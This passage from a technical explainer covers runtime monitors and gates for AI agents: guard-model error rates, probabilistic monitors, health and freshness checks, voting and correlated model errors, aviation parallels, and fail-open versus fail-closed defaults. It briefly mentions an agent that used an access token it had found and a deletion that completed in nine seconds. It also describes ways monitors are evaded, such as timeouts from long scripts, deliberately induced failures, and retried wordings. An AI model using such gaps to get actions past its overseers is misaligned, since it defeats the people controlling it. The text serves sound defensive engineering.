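| A score of 0.55, between the thresholds | Abstention |
| "Unsure", one of the answers the prompt permits | Abstention |
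| An empty reply or a timeout | Monitor error |
| "I can't help with that" | Monitor error |
| A score that is not a number | Monitor error |

The case in the last row is easy to mishandle in code. In most programming languages, the special value "not a number" is neither above nor below any threshold, so code that blocks a request only if its score is below 0.2 will let through a request with this value as its score. The software has to check that the score is valid before comparing it with anything.

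Counting abstentions separately from errors also helps with diagnosis. A sudden rise in abstentions suggests that the agent's work or the monitor's inputs have changed, while a rise in errors suggests a problem with the model service or the code that reads its replies.

### How often guard models are wrong

Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, ran three openly available guard models on 13 datasets of harmful requests, attempts to get around safety rules, hidden instructions and harmless text. These are the average error rates:

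| Guard model | Harmless inputs flagged | Harmful inputs missed |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 10% | 59% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 7% | 46% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 6% | 49% |

Four of the datasets contain instructions hidden in material that a model reads while working. Guard models trained mainly to recognise harmful content may do worse on these, so the miss rates could be lower in the uses their developers intended. But agents do encounter hidden instructions, and a company that picks a guard model for its reputation in content moderation could find that it misses far more of them than expected.

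The false alarm rate depends just as much on the data. Lek and colleagues tested guard models on harmless requests with alarming words, such as "how to kill a mosquito". Qwen3Guard 8B flagged about 20% of them, nearly three times its rate in the table. WildGuard, which was among the most accurate models on their other tests, flagged 23%.

Their calibration results also show that a model can be accurate without its confidence being reliable. Qwen3Guard was best at ranking unsafe text above safe text, but its average ECE was 0.138, while Lek and colleagues' own model, LLaDA-Guard, had a lower 0.0875. LLaDA-Guard estimates how probable the text would be if it were safe and if it were unsafe, and compares the two. Lek and colleagues also counted *overconfident errors*, wrong verdicts with a confidence above 90%, and Qwen3Guard made substantially more of them. These errors are especially harmful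 at a gate with two thresholds because they fall outside the middle band.

Faulkner and colleagues tried to catch such errors with a second model, which receives the input and the guard's decision and estimates the probability that the decision is correct. If the estimate is below a threshold, the system abstains. To simulate a new setting, they trained the second model on 12 of 13 datasets and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each dataset.

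The estimates ranked decisions usefully but were poor probabilities, with an expected calibration error of at least 0.206 in every combination. Without abstention, the guards were wrong in 33% to 44% of the pooled cases. The best second models had to abstain on 64% to 76% of decisions to reduce the error rate among accepted decisions to 10%. These results are optimistic because Faulkner and colleagues took the cut-offs for abstaining from the test results, while an operator has to choose one in advance.

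GPT-5.4, which received ten examples and replied in words, made better predictions. It correctly predicted whether the guard was right in 76% to 84% of cases, compared with 58% to 69% for simply trusting the guard. But GPT-5.4 may just be better than the guard at judging the requests, in which case a company could use it as the guard. Its replies also didn't include probabilities, so there was no score on which to set a threshold.

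### Monitors that predict a violation

A score can also describe what an agent is likely to do next. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) reduces each situation to a few true-or-false facts, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". It counts how often one situation follows another in recorded runs and uses the counts to build a Markov chain. During a new run, it calculates the probability that the agent will stay safe, given its current situation, and intervenes if this probability falls below a threshold θ.

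In tests with a simulated household agent, 40.6% of tasks ended unsafely without a monitor, and the agent completed 59.4%. With θ = 0.9 and a monitor that stopped the agent, 2.6% ended unsafely, but the agent completed 10.4%. When the monitor instead added a warning to the agent's instructions, 14.1% ended unsafely and the agent completed 47.7%.

ProbGuard also predicted violations in a driving simulator. At θ = 0.3 it gave up to 15.84 seconds of warning and raised no alarms in the safe test runs. At θ = 0.7 the longest warning was 38.66 seconds, but the false-alarm rate was 100%, so an alarm could not help an operator tell unsafe runs from safe ones.

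Wang and colleagues learned each chain from 30 runs. They calculate that a formal guarantee that the estimate is within 10 percentage points of the true value, with 95% confidence, would take between 185 and about 100,000 runs, depending on the domain and the kind of guarantee. The guarantee would cover only errors from having too few runs. If the chosen facts leave out something important, such as what the agent did an hour ago, the estimate can be wrong however many runs one collects.

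The probability alone doesn't show how much evidence supports it. ProbGuard adds one to the count of every permitted move so that it doesn't treat unseen moves as impossible. If a situation has two permitted moves and each has occurred once, the probability of each is (1 + 1)/(2 + 2), or 50%. If each has occurred 500 times, the probability is (500 + 1)/(1,000 + 2), which is also 50%. The first figure is close to a guess because it is based on only two observations. A monitor that also reported the counts could abstain in situations with few observations.

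*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) models the agent as a Markov decision process and updates the model while the agent works. This kind of model separates the agent's choice of action from the uncertain result of that action. A program then uses the model to calculate quantities such as the probability of success or the expected number of steps to completion. Koohestani demonstrated AgentGuard on RepairAgent, which fixes software bugs, but didn't measure false alarms or misses. Developers still have to define the states by hand. If an adapter starts sending wrong events, AgentGuard will gradually learn them as the agent's normal behaviour, which could make the fault harder to detect.

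### Does a model's confidence show that it is working?

A model's own confidence takes almost no extra computation to obtain and contains some information about whether its solution is wrong. Schirmer and colleagues tested this by replacing the separate verifier's scores with the probabilities that Mistral had assigned to its own words. They scored each step by the probability of its least probable word fragment. At a false-alarm limit of about 30%, the monitor caught roughly half of the wrong solutions, compared with about 30% for random alarms and over 90% for the separate verifier.

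The raw numbers may be more useful after further processing. Another *ProbGuard* (2026), unrelated to the system by Wang and colleagues, learns to estimate risk from the probabilities behind a model's early output. Its developers report that it was better calibrated than other methods across several models and datasets.

Ferreira and colleagues object that neural networks can be wrong with high confidence, so their raw scores can't serve as a failure detector. The overconfident errors that Lek and colleagues found support this objection. But an outside estimator isn't necessarily better calibrated. The lowest expected calibration error among Faulkner and colleagues' second models was 0.206, higher than the 0.138 that Lek and colleagues found for Qwen3Guard's own scores. The two studies used different datasets, and neither compared the two approaches on the same cases, so this doesn't show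 that self-reported confidence is better.

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing whether a particular request is hard to judge with whether the monitor is receiving its evidence and its verdict is reaching the gate. Confidence can help with the first question. But a lost ticket and a missing approval give the monitor the same input, so neither its own confidence nor an outside model's can tell them apart. In the NeMo Guardrails case, a match never became a block, so even perfect confidence in the match would have changed nothing.

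A monitor has good reason to withhold a verdict when its confidence is low, but high confidence is no evidence that its inputs and connections are intact.

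## How can a monitor be checked while it runs?

Engineers who run aircraft, chemical plants and data centres also need to know whether their safety systems still work. They test those systems during operation, and often run several at once and compare the results. Every such check misses some faults, so it is important to know which faults each one misses.

### Signs of life

A heartbeat is a signal that a component sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running. A watchdog timer counts down to the next heartbeat and raises an alarm or restarts the component if none arrives in time. Together they reveal a crash, a frozen process or a broken connection.

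Such tests take time to detect a failure. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, uses similar tests for its load balancers, which distribute incoming requests among servers. According to AWS's *Health checks for Application Load Balancer target groups*, a load balancer by default tests an ordinary server every 30 seconds, waits up to five seconds for a reply, and takes the server out of service after two failures in a row. A server that stops just after passing a test can therefore stay in service for about a minute. If a company tested the database agent's monitor this often, a nine-second deletion like the one at PocketOS could start and finish before anyone learned that the monitor had stopped working.

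Acting on the first failure would be quicker but would cause more false alarms. A test every 30 seconds makes 2,880 tests a day. If a healthy server fails 1% of them at random, acting on one failure would remove the server about 29 times a day. Requiring two failures in a row would remove it about once every three and a half days.

One part of the program may also keep sending heartbeats while the part that judges requests is stuck. The monitor can avoid this by sending a heartbeat only after it completes an evaluation. AWS's *Choosing the right health check with Elastic Load Balancing* distinguishes liveness checks, local health checks and dependency health checks. For the deletion monitor, these would test whether it responds, can evaluate its rule, and can reach the ticket system, but it could pass all three and still have the wrong rule.

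### Current and plausible evidence

A freshness check rejects data older than a set limit. Suppose the ticket system sends the monitor a list of valid approvals every minute. If the latest list is ten minutes old, something has gone wrong with the connection, even if the list looks normal. The check catches an adapter that keeps sending its last stored list, but only if the ticket system wrote the time on the list. If the adapter stamps each copy with the current time, an old list will look new.

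The result of a freshness check can become outdated, as happened in an AWS outage on October 19 and 20, 2025. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, one program writes plans for the internet addresses of DynamoDB, Amazon's database service, and three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply them. Before it starts applying a plan, an Enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied.

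One Enactor passed this check and then ran into unusually long delays, during which a second Enactor applied a much newer plan. The delayed Enactor did not repeat the check, so it overwrote the new plan with its old one. The second Enactor then deleted the old plan as outdated, which removed every address for the service's main entry point in the region. Customers there could not open new connections to DynamoDB for almost three hours.

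A deletion gate has the same weakness if it checks the approval and then queues the request, because a person may withdraw the approval while the request waits. The gate should check again immediately before the deletion, or combine the check and the deletion into one step that nothing can interrupt.

A plausibility check compares inputs with what is possible or usual. It can reject an approval dated tomorrow, or one for a database that doesn't exist. It can also flag an unusual number of approvals. If people record ten approvals on an average day, at random times, the probability of a day with none is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000, so an empty day strongly suggests a broken connection. But nine approvals in a day is ordinary, so counting approvals won't reveal the loss of a single record. Plausibility checks also can't detect an approval that names a real database but the wrong one.

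Software that handles missing responses may still fail when it receives an incorrect one. AWS had designed its customer support site to bypass the account data subsystem whenever a request to it failed. During the outage, the subsystem returned invalid responses instead, and the site locked out legitimate users.

### A receipt instead of silence

A monitor could issue a receipt for every action it checks, marked "checked, nothing found" when it finds no violation. If the cloud provider's log shows 500 operations and the monitor has issued 480 receipts, 20 operations went unchecked. Either their events got lost on the way to the monitor, or the agent used a route that bypasses the gate. The total has to come from the cloud provider, because an adapter that drops events would also leave them out of its own count.

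The code that performs the check should also write the receipt, which records that the check ran. Gemini CLI's policy enforcer returned "allow" after failed requests, and Drupal's guardrail returned a pass for text it had never searched. Both results would have counted as receipts. A receipt is less likely to be written without a check if it must include something that only the check can supply, such as the number of the matching ticket.

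A receipt doesn't show that the monitor's judgement was correct. If the monitor accepts an approval for the test copy of "orders" as approval to delete the production database, it will issue a receipt with the wrong ticket number. An auditor could find the mistake from that number, but only after the deletion.

### Known cases on the live path

An operator can find faults in judgement and enforcement by sending requests with a known correct answer. For example, the operator creates an empty database, and a test program asks to delete it without approval, using the same tools and adapters as the agent. The gate should block the request. Unlike Liao's canary contracts, this test checks the version and connections in use.

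A test request has to take the same route as a real one, up to the point where the action is blocked or carried out. Sending the request directly to the monitor and reading the verdict would miss a fault like the one in NeMo Guardrails, where the detector found the forbidden text but the toolkit let it through. The tester therefore needs to check that the empty database still exists afterwards.

A gate that blocks everything would also pass this test, so a second test is needed. Someone records an approval for the empty database in the ticket system, and the test program requests the deletion again, which should now succeed. This second test would reveal a connection between the ticket system and the gate that loses every approval, but it would usually miss a connection that loses one in a hundred.

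Test requests can also interfere with monitoring. If the monitor's rule is "no unapproved deletion may ever be requested", a test that requests one leaves a permanent violation in the trace, so it needs its own session. The test requests should also vary. A language-model monitor could learn or infer that requests about a database called "canary" are tests, and a monitor that handles an obvious case correctly may still misjudge an ambiguous ticket.

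The number of tests limits what a company can conclude from them. If the monitor misses violations of a certain type with probability *p*, it catches all *n* independent test cases of that type with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If the monitor catches all of 300 test cases, the company can be 95% confident that its miss rate on such cases is below about 1%.

These faults, most of them from earlier cases, need different checks:

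| Fault | A check that reveals it | A check that misses it |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor has crashed | Heartbeat | Plausibility check inside the monitor |
| An adapter repeats its last stored value | Freshness check with the source's own time | Heartbeat |
| One approval record gets lost | Numbered records, once the next one arrives | Daily count of approvals |
| A match never becomes a block | Unapproved test deletion | Receipt from the detector |
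| A failed model request becomes "allow" | Unapproved test deletion with the model disconnected | The same test with the model connected |
| The ticket names the wrong database | Comparison with a second source | All the others in this table |

### Diagnostic coverage and proof tests

Safety engineers call a monitor's fault dangerous if it could keep the monitor from stopping something unsafe. *Diagnostic coverage* is the share of dangerous faults that automatic checks detect, weighted by how often each occurs:

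*DC = λ*DD* / (λ*DD* + λ*DU*)*

Here λDD is the rate of dangerous faults that the checks detect, and λDU is the rate of those they don't. Suppose that each year a monitor crashes six times, receives stale data three times, and once develops a fault that keeps its verdicts from reaching the gate. A heartbeat alone gives 60% coverage, and adding a freshness check raises it to 90%.

The checks don't necessarily remove 90% of the time without protection. If they reveal each crash or stale input within ten minutes, those nine faults leave the agent unmonitored for at most an hour and a half a year, but the tenth may last for months. The calculation also leaves out faults that nobody has thought of, because their rates are unknown.

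Industrial shutdown systems have long had this problem with silent faults. A valve that should close in an emergency may stay open for years, and nobody can tell by looking whether it has jammed. Engineers therefore run *proof tests*, in which they close the valve completely. Because this stops production, they also run *partial-stroke tests*, in which they move the valve only part of the way. A partial test can't replace the full one because it reveals only some faults. It can also accidentally shut down the plant.

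A fault that starts at a random time between two tests lasts, on average, for half the interval. If faults are rare, the share of time that the system is out of order is therefore roughly

*(1 − C) × λ × T*full*/2 + C × λ × T*part*/2*

where λ is the rate of dangerous faults, *C* is the share of them that the partial test reveals, and the two *T*s are the intervals between full and partial tests.

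Sending one known case through the live path can serve as a partial test of an agent's monitor. A full test would cover every tool and input field, along with failures such as an unreadable reply. If the monitor develops a silent fault once in 1,000 days on average and gets only a full test every 100 days, it is out of order about 5% of the time. Adding a daily partial test that reveals 80% of the faults reduces this to about 1.04%. Faults that the partial test misses account for 1 percentage point of that, so running it hourly would achieve almost nothing. Adding test cases that cover more kinds of fault would help much more.

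### Voting

Even a monitor that passes all its tests will sometimes make mistakes, and running several monitors can reduce them. Engineers call each complete monitor, from its inputs to its verdict, a channel. Suppose the channels make mistakes independently, and each one misses a violation with probability 0.01 and raises a false alarm about a harmless action with probability 0.02.

In a *one-of-two* arrangement, the pair raises an alarm if either channel does. It misses a violation only if both channels miss it, which has probability 0.01² = 0.0001. It avoids a false alarm only if both channels avoid one, so the false-alarm probability is 1 − 0.98² = 0.0396.

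A *two-of-two* arrangement raises the alarm only if both channels do, so it misses more violations than a single channel but raises fewer false alarms. It misses a violation if either channel misses it, which has probability 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199, and it raises a false alarm with probability 0.02² = 0.0004.

*Two-of-three* takes a majority vote. It misses a violation if exactly two channels miss it, which can happen in three ways, or if all three do:

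*3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003*

The same calculation for false alarms gives

*3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.0012*

Majority voting therefore improves both rates, which is why engineers often accept the expense of a third channel.

Now suppose that 5% of each channel's misses have a cause that makes every channel miss the same violation. These shared misses have a probability of 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. Voting cannot reduce this probability, because all the channels are wrong at once. The other misses, with a probability of 0.0095 per channel, remain independent.

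| Arrangement | Misses, all independent | Misses, 5% with a shared cause | False alarms, all independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| One-of-two | 0.0001 | 0.0006 | 0.0396 |
| Two-of-two | 0.0199 | 0.0194 | 0.0004 |
| Two-of-three | 0.0003 | 0.0008 | 0.0012 |

In the two-of-three arrangement, independent misses now contribute about 0.0003 to the miss rate and the shared cause contributes 0.0005, nearly two thirds of the total. Adding ten more channels wouldn't bring the rate below 0.0005. If half of the misses had a shared cause, the three channels together would still have a miss rate of about 0.005, half that of a single channel.

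A silent fault in one channel also changes the error rates. If one of three channels fails and the software counts its silence as "no alarm", the other two must both raise an alarm. This makes the arrangement two-of-two and raises its miss rate from 0.0003 to 0.0199, which is worse than a single working channel. If the software counts the failed channel as a permanent alarm, the arrangement becomes one-of-two, with false alarms on almost 4% of harmless actions. Voting therefore achieves its calculated error rates only if heartbeats and test cases reveal a failed channel quickly.

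### How independent are language models?

Three monitors built on language models may share more than 5% of their misses, because developers train the models on much of the same text and a company may give all three monitors the same instructions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a job-application screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. If each question had four options and the models picked wrong answers at random, they would give the same one about a third of the time.

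Models from the same provider or with the same architecture tended to make more similar mistakes. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their providers and architectures differed, so three leading models from three companies may be less independent than one would expect.

The voting calculation needs the probability that one monitor misses a violation when another has missed it. The 60% can't replace the 5% in that calculation, because two monitors that wrongly allow an action always agree, "allow" being the only wrong answer. A company can measure the probability it needs only on cases like its own. Suppose it runs 10,000 known violations through two monitors and each misses 100. If the misses were independent, about one violation would get past both. If 40 get past both, a one-of-two arrangement has a miss rate of 0.4%, forty times the rate found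 by multiplying the two monitors' miss rates.

Such measurements need a lot of data. By the 3/*n* rule, confirming a joint miss rate below 0.0003 would take about 10,000 violations with no joint misses, and Anthropic had only 52 real cases of its agent overstepping. Attackers make the problem worse because they can try many wordings until one works, and a wording that gets past one model may well get past a similar one.

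Combining different methods seems more promising than adding another model. A fixed rule that looks up a ticket number is unlikely to misread an ambiguous sentence the way a language model might. But if they depend on the same ticket system, a lost record will still make both wrong.

### Qantas flight 72

On October 7, 2008, an Airbus A330 cruising at 37,000 feet acted on false data from one of its channels, even though it had three. The plane was Qantas flight 72, flying from Singapore to Perth. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) describes its investigation in *In-flight upset* (2011).

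The aircraft had three units that measured its speed, its position in the air and its angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing. If this angle becomes too large, the wing can stall, and the normal remedy is to lower the nose. One unit began to send brief false values, or spikes, while the other two worked normally. Many of the spikes probably arose because the unit's processor combined the value of one measurement with the label of another.

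The flight computers compared all three angles. They normally used the average of the first two, but if one of those two differed greatly from the other readings, they used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This worked for a single spike but failed when a second spike came 1.2 seconds after the first, just as the computers stopped using the stored value. They treated the false angle as real and pushed the nose down.

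The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone who wasn't wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. A second, weaker dive followed less than three minutes later.

The faulty unit had built-in tests for almost every failure its designers expected, but none for this one, and it marked the false angles as valid. It worked normally after being switched off and on again, so a proof test after the flight might have found nothing wrong. The same unit had produced such spikes in 2006.

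The ATSB counted three occurrences of the unit's fault in more than 128 million hours of operation, and only this one led to a dive. The comparison worked extremely well by that measure. But the designers hadn't fully considered frequent spikes, and the weakness didn't show up in reviews, simulations or tests during development. Airbus later redesigned how the computers process the angle.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

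The Boeing 737 MAX originally made no such comparison before a critical automatic action. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) lowers the nose when the angle of attack is high, and it relied on a single sensor. False readings activated it on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. When the pilots countered the movement with a switch on the control wheel, MCAS could activate again five seconds after they released the switch, according to a review by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2020).

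Boeing meant every 737 MAX to warn its pilots when the readings from its two sensors differed. But the warning worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display. In 737 MAXs without that display, the absence of a warning gave no information about the sensors.

In the revised software, MCAS compares the readings from both sensors. If the readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, MCAS switches off for the rest of the flight and a light alerts the pilots. Boeing chose 5.5 degrees to allow for normal differences between two sensors on opposite sides of the fuselage. The software can't identify the faulty sensor from two readings alone, but it doesn't need to, because it stops using both.

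The FAA distinguishes two kinds of sensor failure. If a sensor's circuit breaks, the unit that reads it stops marking its data as valid, and MCAS continues with the other sensor. If a bird bends the sensor's vane, or a repair leaves it miscalibrated as on the Lion Air flight, the circuit still works, so the unit marks wrong values as valid and only comparing the two sensors reveals the fault. After a detected electrical failure, MCAS has no second sensor to compare against. The FAA considers a second failure on the same flight extremely improbable, and the new software limits MCAS to one movement of at most 2.5 degrees each time the angle of attack becomes high.

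Another addition checks the calculations by having each of the two flight computers compare its own commands for the stabiliser, the movable surface on the tail, with the other's. For a fair comparison, the standby computer uses the same data as the one in control. On test flights, differences between the computers' inputs had turned on a warning light, so Boeing aligned the inputs further. This reduces false alarms, but two computers with the same wrong input will produce the same wrong command. Boeing therefore added another monitor for one of the signals they now share.

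The same choice arises with an agent. Comparing two models that read the same ticket can reveal a logic fault in one of them, but not a lost ticket. A second monitor that reads approvals from a separate record can reveal the loss, though the two monitors will sometimes disagree just because one record arrives later. Their comparison therefore needs a tolerance in seconds, much as MCAS needs one in degrees.

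The 737 MAX also tests whether its computers can act on a disagreement. At computer startup and after every landing, the software checks the switches that would cut off a faulty computer's commands. The equivalent test for an agent is whether the gate can still block a deletion.

### Many alarms at once

When many monitors raise an alarm at once, the number of alarms is evidence about the cause. Suppose a company runs 100 agents, and each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking a rule in any given hour. The probability that 20 or more do so in the same hour is less than 1 in 10³⁸. If the ticket system fails for one hour a year, the probability that it fails in any given hour is about 1 in 8,760. Twenty simultaneous alarms therefore point to a shared cause, such as a ticket system failure, rather than 20 independent violations.

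The shared cause could also be in the agents, such as a faulty model update or a malicious document they all read. Comparing the agents that triggered alarms with those that didn't helps locate the cause. If every agent that uses a certain adapter triggers an alarm, regardless of the agent's model or task, the adapter is the likely cause. If agents running a new model trigger alarms across several adapters, the agents are more likely to be at fault.

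False alarms spread in this way during the AWS outage of October 2025, after engineers had repaired the DynamoDB addresses. New servers went into service before their network settings reached them. Some failed health checks even though the load balancers and the servers behind them were healthy. They then alternated between passing and failing, which kept moving them in and out of service.

These changes increased the load on the health-check system, which delayed its checks. The delays triggered an automatic response that took whole groups of load-balancer capacity out of service, leaving some applications with too little capacity for their traffic. AWS detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. At 9:36 a.m. its engineers switched off the automatic response, which brought the healthy capacity back and ended the connection errors. They switched it on again at 2:09 p.m. AWS also announced a limit on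 how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail.

If every server in a group appears unhealthy, AWS's application load balancer ignores the health checks and sends requests to all of them. AWS also lets customers set thresholds at which traffic goes to unhealthy servers or moves to another location. Ignoring the checks makes sense for web servers because the checks are often more likely to fail completely than the servers are. Even if the servers have all failed, sending them requests usually does little further harm.

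A load balancer can also report a server as "unhealthy" because of its own internal error. AWS attaches a reason code to each failure, and its prefix shows whether the problem arose on the load balancer's side or the server's. A similar code on an agent's alarm would help an operator find a monitor error, but not a lost approval.

Ignoring simultaneous alarms is riskier with agents than with servers. If a malicious document has misled many agents at once, letting all their actions through could do far more harm than sending requests to broken servers.

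While the alarms continue, an operator can send the approved test deletion through the live path. If the gate blocks it, the monitor or its evidence is faulty, although some agents may also be misbehaving. If the gate lets it through, new approvals are reaching the monitor, and the operator should check whether older records were lost and examine what the agents were trying to do.

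## What should happen to an action when the monitor gives no usable verdict?

An operator may need an hour to find out whether the agent or the monitor is at fault, but a gate that is holding a deletion has to act sooner. A gate is *fail-open* if it lets the action through when it has no usable verdict, and *fail-closed* if it blocks the action. It can also hold the action and try the monitor again, fall back on a simpler check, or ask a person. The cost of each policy depends on whether the request was safe:

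| Policy | The monitor is down and the request is safe | The monitor is down and the request is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Let it through | No cost | The harm happens |
| Block it | The work stops until somebody repairs the monitor | No harm |
| Hold and retry | A delay | No harm during the hold, but the gate still needs a rule for when the hold ends |
| Use a simpler check | The gate blocks some safe requests | The harm happens if the simpler check doesn't cover it |
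| Ask a person | A wait, and the person's time | The harm happens if the person doesn't notice the problem |

Suppose a monitor returns no verdict on 2% of safe requests and 2% of unsafe ones. When it does return a verdict, it misses 1% of unsafe requests and wrongly rejects 0.5% of safe ones. A fail-open gate then lets through 2.98% of unsafe requests, about three times the monitor's own miss rate. A fail-closed gate lets through 0.98% but blocks 2.49% of safe requests, about five times the monitor's false-alarm rate.

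Which is worse depends on the action. Let *p* be the probability that a request is unsafe, given that the monitor has failed to judge it. If *H* is the harm from letting an unsafe request through and *B* is the cost of blocking a safe one, blocking is cheaper when

*p > B / (B + H)*

If losing "orders" would create 1,000 hours of work and a blocked deletion creates one hour, the gate should block whenever *p* is above about 0.1%. If the agent is only trying to copy a database, and an unwanted copy takes six minutes to remove, the gate should allow the request unless *p* is above 91%. A single fail mode for all of an agent's actions will therefore be wrong for some of them.

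The share of all requests that are unsafe is the right value for *p* only if the monitor's failures are unrelated to the content of the requests. A long script that hides a deletion, for example, may make a language-model monitor run out of time. Somebody may also cause a monitor failure on purpose, either to get an action past a fail-open gate or to halt an agent behind a fail-closed one.

### What two products do by default

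Mend sells a toolkit of guardrails for language-model applications. According to Mend's *Error handling*, by default a check that fails to run does not stop the request. The result has one flag for the failed execution and another for a policy violation, which stays off. In strict mode, the toolkit raises the failure as an error so the application can block the request.

Separate flags are better than the ordinary "allow" that Gemini CLI's policy enforcer returns after a failure, but the developer still has to read both flags. The violation flag is off after both a clean check and a failed one, so an application that reads only this flag will treat the two results the same way.

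Cisco's DefenseClaw inspects the prompts and tool calls of coding agents such as Claude Code. Cisco's *Fail modes* describes one setting for when the inspection service is unreachable or reports an internal error, and another for when it returns a response that is malformed or doesn't contain a decision. By default, DefenseClaw prints a warning and lets the action through in both cases.

Cisco justifies the first default by saying that developers' tools would otherwise stop working whenever the service restarts. It recommends blocking on both kinds of failure only for regulated systems with several customers, where no inspection may be missed. The agent then stops working during even a brief restart, so Cisco advises operators to set up an alert that notifies someone as soon as the service goes down.

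Cisco recommends leaving both settings open on developers' laptops. By the calculation above, that makes sense only if the agent on the laptop can't do much harm. But the coding agent at PocketOS used an access token it had found, so where an agent runs doesn't reliably show what it can reach.

DefenseClaw has an older setting for each coding agent, also named "fail mode", which defaults to "closed", but the scripts that hold the agent's actions ignore it. An operator who sees "closed" there could easily conclude that the gate blocks actions on failure, when it lets them all through.

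### Four verdicts and a failure policy

AgenticRV, Ferrando's monitoring system, converts each monitor's result into one of four verdicts: permit, reject, inconclusive or error. For example, one of his monitors returns *unsafe_destination* or *secret_content* for a bad report, and AgenticRV converts both to "reject". The decision manager can then combine verdicts from otherwise unrelated monitors.

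A developer has to choose this conversion carefully, because "permit" concerns one request, while LTL3's verdicts concern the whole run. LTL3's "inconclusive" is normal during harmless work, so the gate shouldn't treat it as a missing verdict. A sensible conversion for the deletion gate would be:

| Result from the monitor | Common verdict |
|---|---|
| LTL3 "satisfied" | Permit |
| LTL3 "inconclusive", with the request already in the trace | Permit |
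| LTL3 "violated" | Reject |
| A language model's score between the two thresholds | Inconclusive |
| "Undefined", because a necessary observation is missing | Inconclusive |
| A timeout, a crash or an unreadable reply | Error |

The second row is correct for this rule because an unapproved deletion would already have produced "violated". The common verdict "inconclusive" then applies only when the monitor works but can't judge this request.

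If a monitor in AgenticRV misses its deadline, fails or returns nothing, the decision manager applies the failure policy the developer configured. Under a fail-open policy, an action can proceed without a usable verdict, even from a monitor marked as mandatory. Under a fail-closed policy, the system blocks the action if the adapter can block at that point and the monitor is authorized to trigger a block. A verdict that arrives after the decision can't change it.

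The failure policy matters even when a developer replaces one monitor with another that gives the same verdicts. Ferrando proves that such a replacement leaves the gate's decisions unchanged if the new monitor also matches the old one in its failures, deadlines and authority to block. Replacing a fixed rule with a language model that agrees with it whenever it answers, but times out on one request in fifty, will change some decisions.

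No monitor failed in Ferrando's main experiments, so they provide no evidence about how well the failure policy works. His software tests do cover timeouts and late answers.

### The proof that a gate prevents harm

Ferrando's prevention result shows where a fail-open gate loses its guarantee. Let *u* be the sequence of effects completed so far, *x* the action the gate is holding, and *ux* the sequence that would result from letting *x* through. *L* is the set of acceptable sequences. It contains the empty sequence ε and every beginning of any sequence in it.

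For the deletion rule, the sequences must also include approvals and their withdrawals. These events don't go through the gate, but recording one never makes an acceptable sequence unacceptable.

The result rests on four assumptions:

1. Every effect passes through a gate.
2. The system performs checks and effects one at a time, so that the gate checks *x* against the true *u*.
3. The gate rejects *x* whenever *ux* is not in *L*.
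4. A rejection or a failure of the monitor blocks *x*, and the adapter carries out the block.

Under these assumptions, the sequence of completed effects is always in *L*. The proof is by induction on the number of effects. The sequence starts as ε, which is in *L*. Suppose the current sequence *u* is in *L* and the agent requests *x*. If the gate blocks *x*, the sequence is still *u*. If the gate lets *x* through, then by assumption 4 the monitor neither rejected *x* nor failed. By assumption 3, it would have rejected *x* if *ux* were outside *L*. So *ux* is in *L*, and the same argument applies to the next request.

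With a fail-open gate, the second half of the argument fails. The gate may have let *x* through because the monitor failed, so letting it through doesn't show that *ux* is in *L*. One such action is enough to end the guarantee for the rest of the run. Every beginning of an acceptable sequence is acceptable, so no later event can make an unacceptable sequence acceptable. If one unapproved deletion gets through, a gate that keeps testing whether *ux* is in *L* will block everything afterwards, even restoring the database from a backup. Somebody then has to repair the damage and define a new starting point.

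Assumption 2 is easy to violate by accident. Suppose each approval covers one deletion, and two agents each request a deletion under the same approval. If the gate checks both requests before either deletion happens, it finds the approval unused both times and allows both deletions.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that avoids this problem. The gate checks an agent's tool calls against a policy written in Lean 4, a programming language and proof checker. It records a reservation before an admitted call runs, so a second request can't use the same approval, even if the first deletion hasn't finished.

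LEANGUARD also prevents a less obvious way of failing open. Suppose the policy allows a deletion if somebody has approved it and nobody has withdrawn the approval. If the lookup for withdrawals times out and the software records "false" as a seemingly cautious default, the policy's "not withdrawn" condition becomes true and the gate allows the deletion. LEANGUARD keeps evaluation errors separate from "false" and admits a call only if every relevant part of the policy evaluates without an error. Sankar and colleagues prove that the program's decisions match the policy's formal meaning, including this condition on errors. The proof assumes that the adapter reports the state of the environment accurately, so a lost approval record would still lead to a wrong decision.

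### Blocking the attempt without blocking what follows

The prevention result concerns effects, whereas many monitors judge attempts. As the first section explained, such a monitor can stay at "violated" after a blocked attempt, and a gate that relies on it then refuses later safe requests. Ferrando recommends a gate that judges the current request from the relevant history, while a separate monitor keeps the old violation on record:

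| Event | Monitor of attempts | Gate for the current request |
|---|---|---|
| The agent requests *delete(orders)* without approval | Violated | Reject |
| A person approves the deletion | Violated | No request to judge |
| The agent requests *delete(orders)* again | Violated | Permit |

Resetting the monitor after each blocked request would erase approvals and withdrawals that the gate still needs. The monitor would then block a deletion that had been approved, and might allow one whose approval had been withdrawn. In Ferrando's experiment with approvals in LangGraph and reports over MCP, the gate rejected a report that contained a secret and then, without a reset, permitted a public report under the same approval.

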